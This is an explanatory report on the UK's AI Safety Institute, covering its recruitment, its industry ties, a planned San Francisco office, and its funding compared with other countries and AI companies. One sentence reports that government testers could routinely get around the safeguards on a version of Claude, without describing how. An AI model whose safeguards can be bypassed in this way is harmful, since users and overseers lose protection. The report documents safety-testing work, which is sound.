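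Irving thought most people in AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Safety work in a company could also speed up AI development in general, and he was relieved to leave that dilemma behind. Someone who leaves for these reasons is unlikely to be especially protective of the industry, although not every recruit will have shared them.

The Institute has also published findings that were unwelcome to the companies. TIME reported that British and American testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. These findings are some evidence that staff were not shielding the industry, but the Institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated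 every company equally.

Secondments from AI companies would have created a more direct conflict of interest, because the company would still have employed the researcher. It is unclear whether any developer of frontier models lent staff to the Institute.

So few people had the necessary experience that almost any competent team would have had ties to the industry, even if the Institute had refused to hire from the companies. Summerfield came from a university but had worked with DeepMind for years. ARC Evals, a partner, had worked for two of the companies whose models the Institute wanted to test, and Hogarth had held shares in Faculty, another partner. Clear rules on shareholdings and on who could test which models would have been a more practical safeguard than a hiring ban, and DSIT could have published them without losing any recruits' expertise.

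### The San Francisco office

On 20 May 2024, the day before the AI summit in Seoul, Donelan announced that the Institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. Electronic Specifier's *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco* described the office as a complement to the London headquarters. A research director would lead its first team of technical staff. Hogarth wrote that people would "soon" be able to work for the Institute in Silicon Valley. He had promised to advertise those jobs but had not yet done so, while vacancies in London were already open.

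The first of the government's three main reasons for planning a San Francisco office was recruitment, since many AI researchers lived in the Bay Area and might not want to move to London. Depending on the terms it offered, an American office could also have hired people whom DSIT's nationality rules made difficult to hire in Britain. Pay would still have been a problem, because the companies that could offer recruits the most were nearby.

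Another reason for the office was to be near those companies. The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* presented this as the main purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both had their headquarters in the city, and regular meetings might have helped the Institute negotiate access to models and discuss test results. They could also have made it harder for the Institute to stay independent of the industry.

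The government also wanted to strengthen its relationship with the United States. Donelan had signed an agreement in April for the British and American institutes to test models together, and the AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists close collaboration with the US AI Safety Institute as one of the office's aims. San Francisco was not an obvious choice for this, because the American institute's offices were in Maryland and Colorado, according to a later report in TIME. A British team in California would have been in a more convenient time zone but still a flight away from them.

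There is no known first-hand record of the office opening, who led it or how many people worked there. Two days after the announcement, Sunak called a general election, which he lost in July. The change of government may have delayed or ended the plan, but there is no direct evidence of this. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in their review of the Institute's first year, though they discussed its work with the United States and were trying to attract new staff. The Institute may have employed a few people in California without publicising it.

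There is no sign that the office operates today. The Institute's current description of itself does not mention it, and the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026), a job advert with a June deadline, listed London as the only location. Irving would have been a natural choice to lead a Bay Area office, but he gave up his full-time role this year to move back there, although his plan to start a non-profit may explain why he did not stay.

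### Staff in 2026

The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since grown well beyond its original target. In June 2026 it had about 200 staff, of whom it counts "100+" as technical. That is more than three times the number of technical staff Hogarth announced in May 2024, if the two counts cover the same kinds of job. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that figure probably covered only the technical team.

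## How much money did it have, and how did that compare with other countries?

The government gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then the Institute, £100 million for the two financial years from April 2023 to March 2025. That averages £50 million a year, the figure usually quoted as the Institute's annual budget. It is unclear how much of the money the Institute spent. Its budget was about six times that of its American counterpart, and it had priority access to public supercomputers. Its funding is now about £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million.

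### The £100 million

The £100 million was originally the Taskforce's, and the Institute took over only the Taskforce's safety work. DSIT did not say in the founding paper whether any of the money was kept for the Taskforce's other duties, so the Institute's share may have been less than £100 million.

Emran Mian, the DSIT director general, gave the clearest official account of the Institute's funding six days after its launch. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November records him telling Dawn Butler MP that the Institute was "funded for £100 million" over "this financial year and the next". British financial years run from April to March, so the money covered April 2023 to March 2025, an average of £50 million a year.

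Some of the Institute's money came from other government departments. In a memorandum to Parliament on its 2024–25 budget, DSIT (2024) mentioned transfers from other departments to support the original Taskforce. It also listed a £6.5 million increase in contributions to the Institute "from several departments", which it did not name. It is unclear whether these contributions were part of the £100 million or additional to it.

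The summit at Bletchley Park cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is more than half of the Institute's average annual budget. DSIT did not specify which budget the money came from, and there is no evidence that it came from the Taskforce's. If it had, the Institute would have had much less left for research.

### The annual budget and the promise for the decade

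£50 million a year is an average, because neither Mian nor the founding paper divided the £100 million between the two years. The split was probably uneven. The Taskforce started with one frontier AI researcher and spent much of 2023 recruiting, so it would have made sense to allocate more to the second year.

The split matters because DSIT promised in the founding paper to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade". The promise therefore applied to the second year's allocation rather than to the average. Five more years of funding, up to March 2030, would cost £250 million if that allocation was £50 million, or £300 million if it was £60 million.

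The funding was also conditional on the Institute demonstrating "the continued requirement for that level of public funds". DSIT did not set out who would judge this, or how. Mian did not mention this condition when he told MPs that the government would maintain the funding level until the end of the decade. He explained that ministers had wanted to "create certainty".

The promise offered less certainty than that, because Parliament approves departmental spending every year and the Treasury sets budgets only a few years ahead, in spending reviews. The review that covered the Institute's first £100 million ended in March 2025, and a different government might have had other priorities after that. Still, the promise probably helped recruitment, since a researcher would have been more reluctant to leave a company or university for a body whose money might run out in 18 months.

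Mian also argued that the case for publicly funding evaluation research was strongest while the science was new and there was most to learn.

### What the Institute spent

New organisations often spend less than their budget because hiring takes time, and in May 2024 the Institute was still well short of its target of 50 to 60 technical researchers. But it also had to pay for outside contractors and computing, so it may not have underspent by much.

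DSIT's budget documents do not show how much money the Institute had, because Parliament approves the department's spending under broad headings and none of them is specific to the Institute. The £6.5 million from other departments, for example, appears under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors". The department initially asked Parliament for about £14.5 billion for 2024–25, most of it for scientific research, and £50 million would have been about a third of one per cent of that.

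Later in the financial year, DSIT moved £4.9 million of the Institute's money from administration to capital, which in government accounts includes research and development as well as buildings and equipment (DSIT, 2025). It also moved £16.2 million from programme spending to administration for the Institute and the National Cyber Security Programme together. These transfers changed how the department classified the money but not how much the Institute had.

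Neither memorandum gives the Institute's total budget or spending. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), which covers the year to 31 March 2025, is the most likely official source for a spending figure. The amounts that ministers, officials and journalists usually quote are all budgets, best read as what the Institute was allowed to spend.

### Computing and other support in kind

The Institute also received support not counted in its budget, most importantly priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public network of supercomputers for AI researchers. The network's largest machine was to be Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which DSIT expected to be among the most powerful AI supercomputers in Europe.

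The Institute needed a supercomputer for only some of its work. When it tested a model through a chat interface, the model ran on the company's machines. But some companies release the whole model for anyone to download and alter. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that in those cases the testing needed to cover the full model. Testers then have to find somewhere to run it, and large models need a lot of specialised hardware. The Institute's own research, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards still work, could need even more.

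Priority access was of little use at first because the main computer, in Bristol, was not ready. On 13 December 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she expected it to come into service the following summer and a smaller facility in Cambridge to open within weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Officials were still working out who could use the network and on what terms. Donelan ruled out using taxpayers' money to provide computing for companies like Google.

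DSIT later found that the AI Research Resource needed less money in 2024–25 than budgeted, and returned the difference to the Treasury. It did not explain why less was needed, or publish how much computing time the Institute used. The cash value of the Institute's access therefore can't be calculated, but buying the same computing commercially could have taken a large share of a £50 million budget.

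Other support, such as its chair's unpaid work and the companies' unreleased models, is even harder to value.

### Comparison with other countries

Several governments set up similar bodies in 2024, but their published budgets cover different periods and kinds of work:

| Body | Funding | Period | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million, including the Taskforce's money | April 2023 to March 2025 | Testing advanced models, safety research and sharing information |
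| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | October 2023 to September 2024 | Testing models and writing guidelines for AI safety |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million | From 2022, for the research centre that became the institute | Research and testing to make AI trustworthy |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No confirmed figure | Not known | Methods and guidance for evaluating AI safety |
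| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million, as reported | Start-up funding, period unclear | Enforcing EU law on general-purpose models and promoting AI |

Canada is the easiest country to compare with Britain, because its institute had a similar purpose and its budget covered a stated period. That budget of C$10 million a year was worth about £6 million at 2024 exchange rates, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual average. The Canadian institute opened only in November 2024, so it had little time to spend money that year.

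Singapore's government gave the S$50 million to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, two years before naming the centre as the country's AI safety institute. Japan housed its institute in an existing public agency, so the institute's costs are hard to separate from the agency's.

The EU AI Office's reported start-up funding was close to the British institute's budget for one year, but its job was much broader. It was to enforce parts of the EU's AI Act, which gave it legal powers that the British institute lacked, and only some of its staff would work on safety testing. Donelan told MPs that officials in Brussels expected the office to take two to three years to become fully functional. She said the British institute, by contrast, could already evaluate models.

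Britain's institute had a little over six times as much money per year as the US AI Safety Institute. TIME reported in January 2025 that the British institute had £100 million, or $127 million, and "around 10 times" the American institute's budget. That ratio is higher because the £100 million was for two financial years, while the $10 million that Congress allowed for the American institute was for one. At TIME's exchange rate, the British institute had about $64 million (£50 million) a year.

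Even that estimate is rough, though no plausible correction would reverse the result. The $10 million was an upper limit, and the American institute could also use the staff and laboratories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that housed it. The British average may be too low for 2024, when both institutes were operating.

### Was Britain spending more than any other country?

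In the founding paper, DSIT claimed that Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Donelan repeated the claim three times in her December hearing, partly to answer MPs who asked why the government was not introducing an AI bill.

If the claim refers only to specialised government institutes, it was probably true. Britain's institute had more money than that of any other country in the table with a confirmed figure, and in late 2023 it had few rivals. The US had only just announced its institute, and Canada had not yet promised money for one.

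The broader claim is much harder to support. DSIT counted the whole £100 million as safety funding, although the Taskforce had other duties. It did not define AI safety spending or publish the figures it had used for other countries. Governments pay for work on reliable and secure AI through university grants, defence research and intelligence agencies, much of it under other names and some of it in secret. American spending of this kind could easily have exceeded £50 million a year. China's spending is even harder to estimate.

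The claim also does not cover British spending on controlling AI, as opposed to studying it. At the same hearing, Donelan cited £2 million for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of existing regulators that work together on technology. This grant was a fiftieth of the Institute's first £100 million, although the regulators had legal powers and the Institute did not. The regulators also had their own budgets, so the two sums do not measure all of Britain's spending on regulation and research, but they give some idea of where ministers were putting new money.

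### Comparison with AI companies

The Institute's budget looked much smaller when compared with AI companies' spending. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. That is slightly less than the Institute's average annual budget of $64 million. He expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion, in each new model they released in 2024. The top of that range is more than 90 times the Institute's average annual budget.

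Clifford was repeating a rumour about GPT-4 and making a forecast about its successors, so these amounts show only the rough scale of spending. The Institute also did not need to match the companies' spending to find dangerous weaknesses in their products, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Donelan said that the government's investment in computing was not a first step towards a British large language model.

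The difference in resources still affected the Institute's work. The companies outbid it for researchers, and they had the money to release new models faster than a small public body could study them.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The usual figure for the Institute's budget is now £66 million a year. If its allocation for 2024–25 was £50 million, this is an increase of about a third before inflation. But the first £100 million may instead have been split into £34 million in the first year and £66 million in the second, in which case the government has kept its promise to continue the second year's funding. There is no official breakdown. Either way, the Institute's funding survived the change of government in 2024.

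In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute's alignment project would distribute up to £15 million to outside researchers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The grants are for research into keeping advanced AI systems controllable and making sure they follow human instructions. It is unclear how much of the £15 million comes from the Institute's own budget.

Company spending has grown far faster. The Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put spending by the leading global companies at about £500 billion for the year during a Lords debate on the new government's plans in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly. That is more than 7,000 times the Institute's annual budget, although most such spending goes on building and running AI rather than making it safe.

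The Treasury announced a further £120 million for the Institute in October 2026, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. It is unclear which years the money covers, or whether all of it comes on top of the existing £66 million a year. If it does, spreading it over three years would raise the Institute's annual funding to £106 million, or to £90 million over five years.
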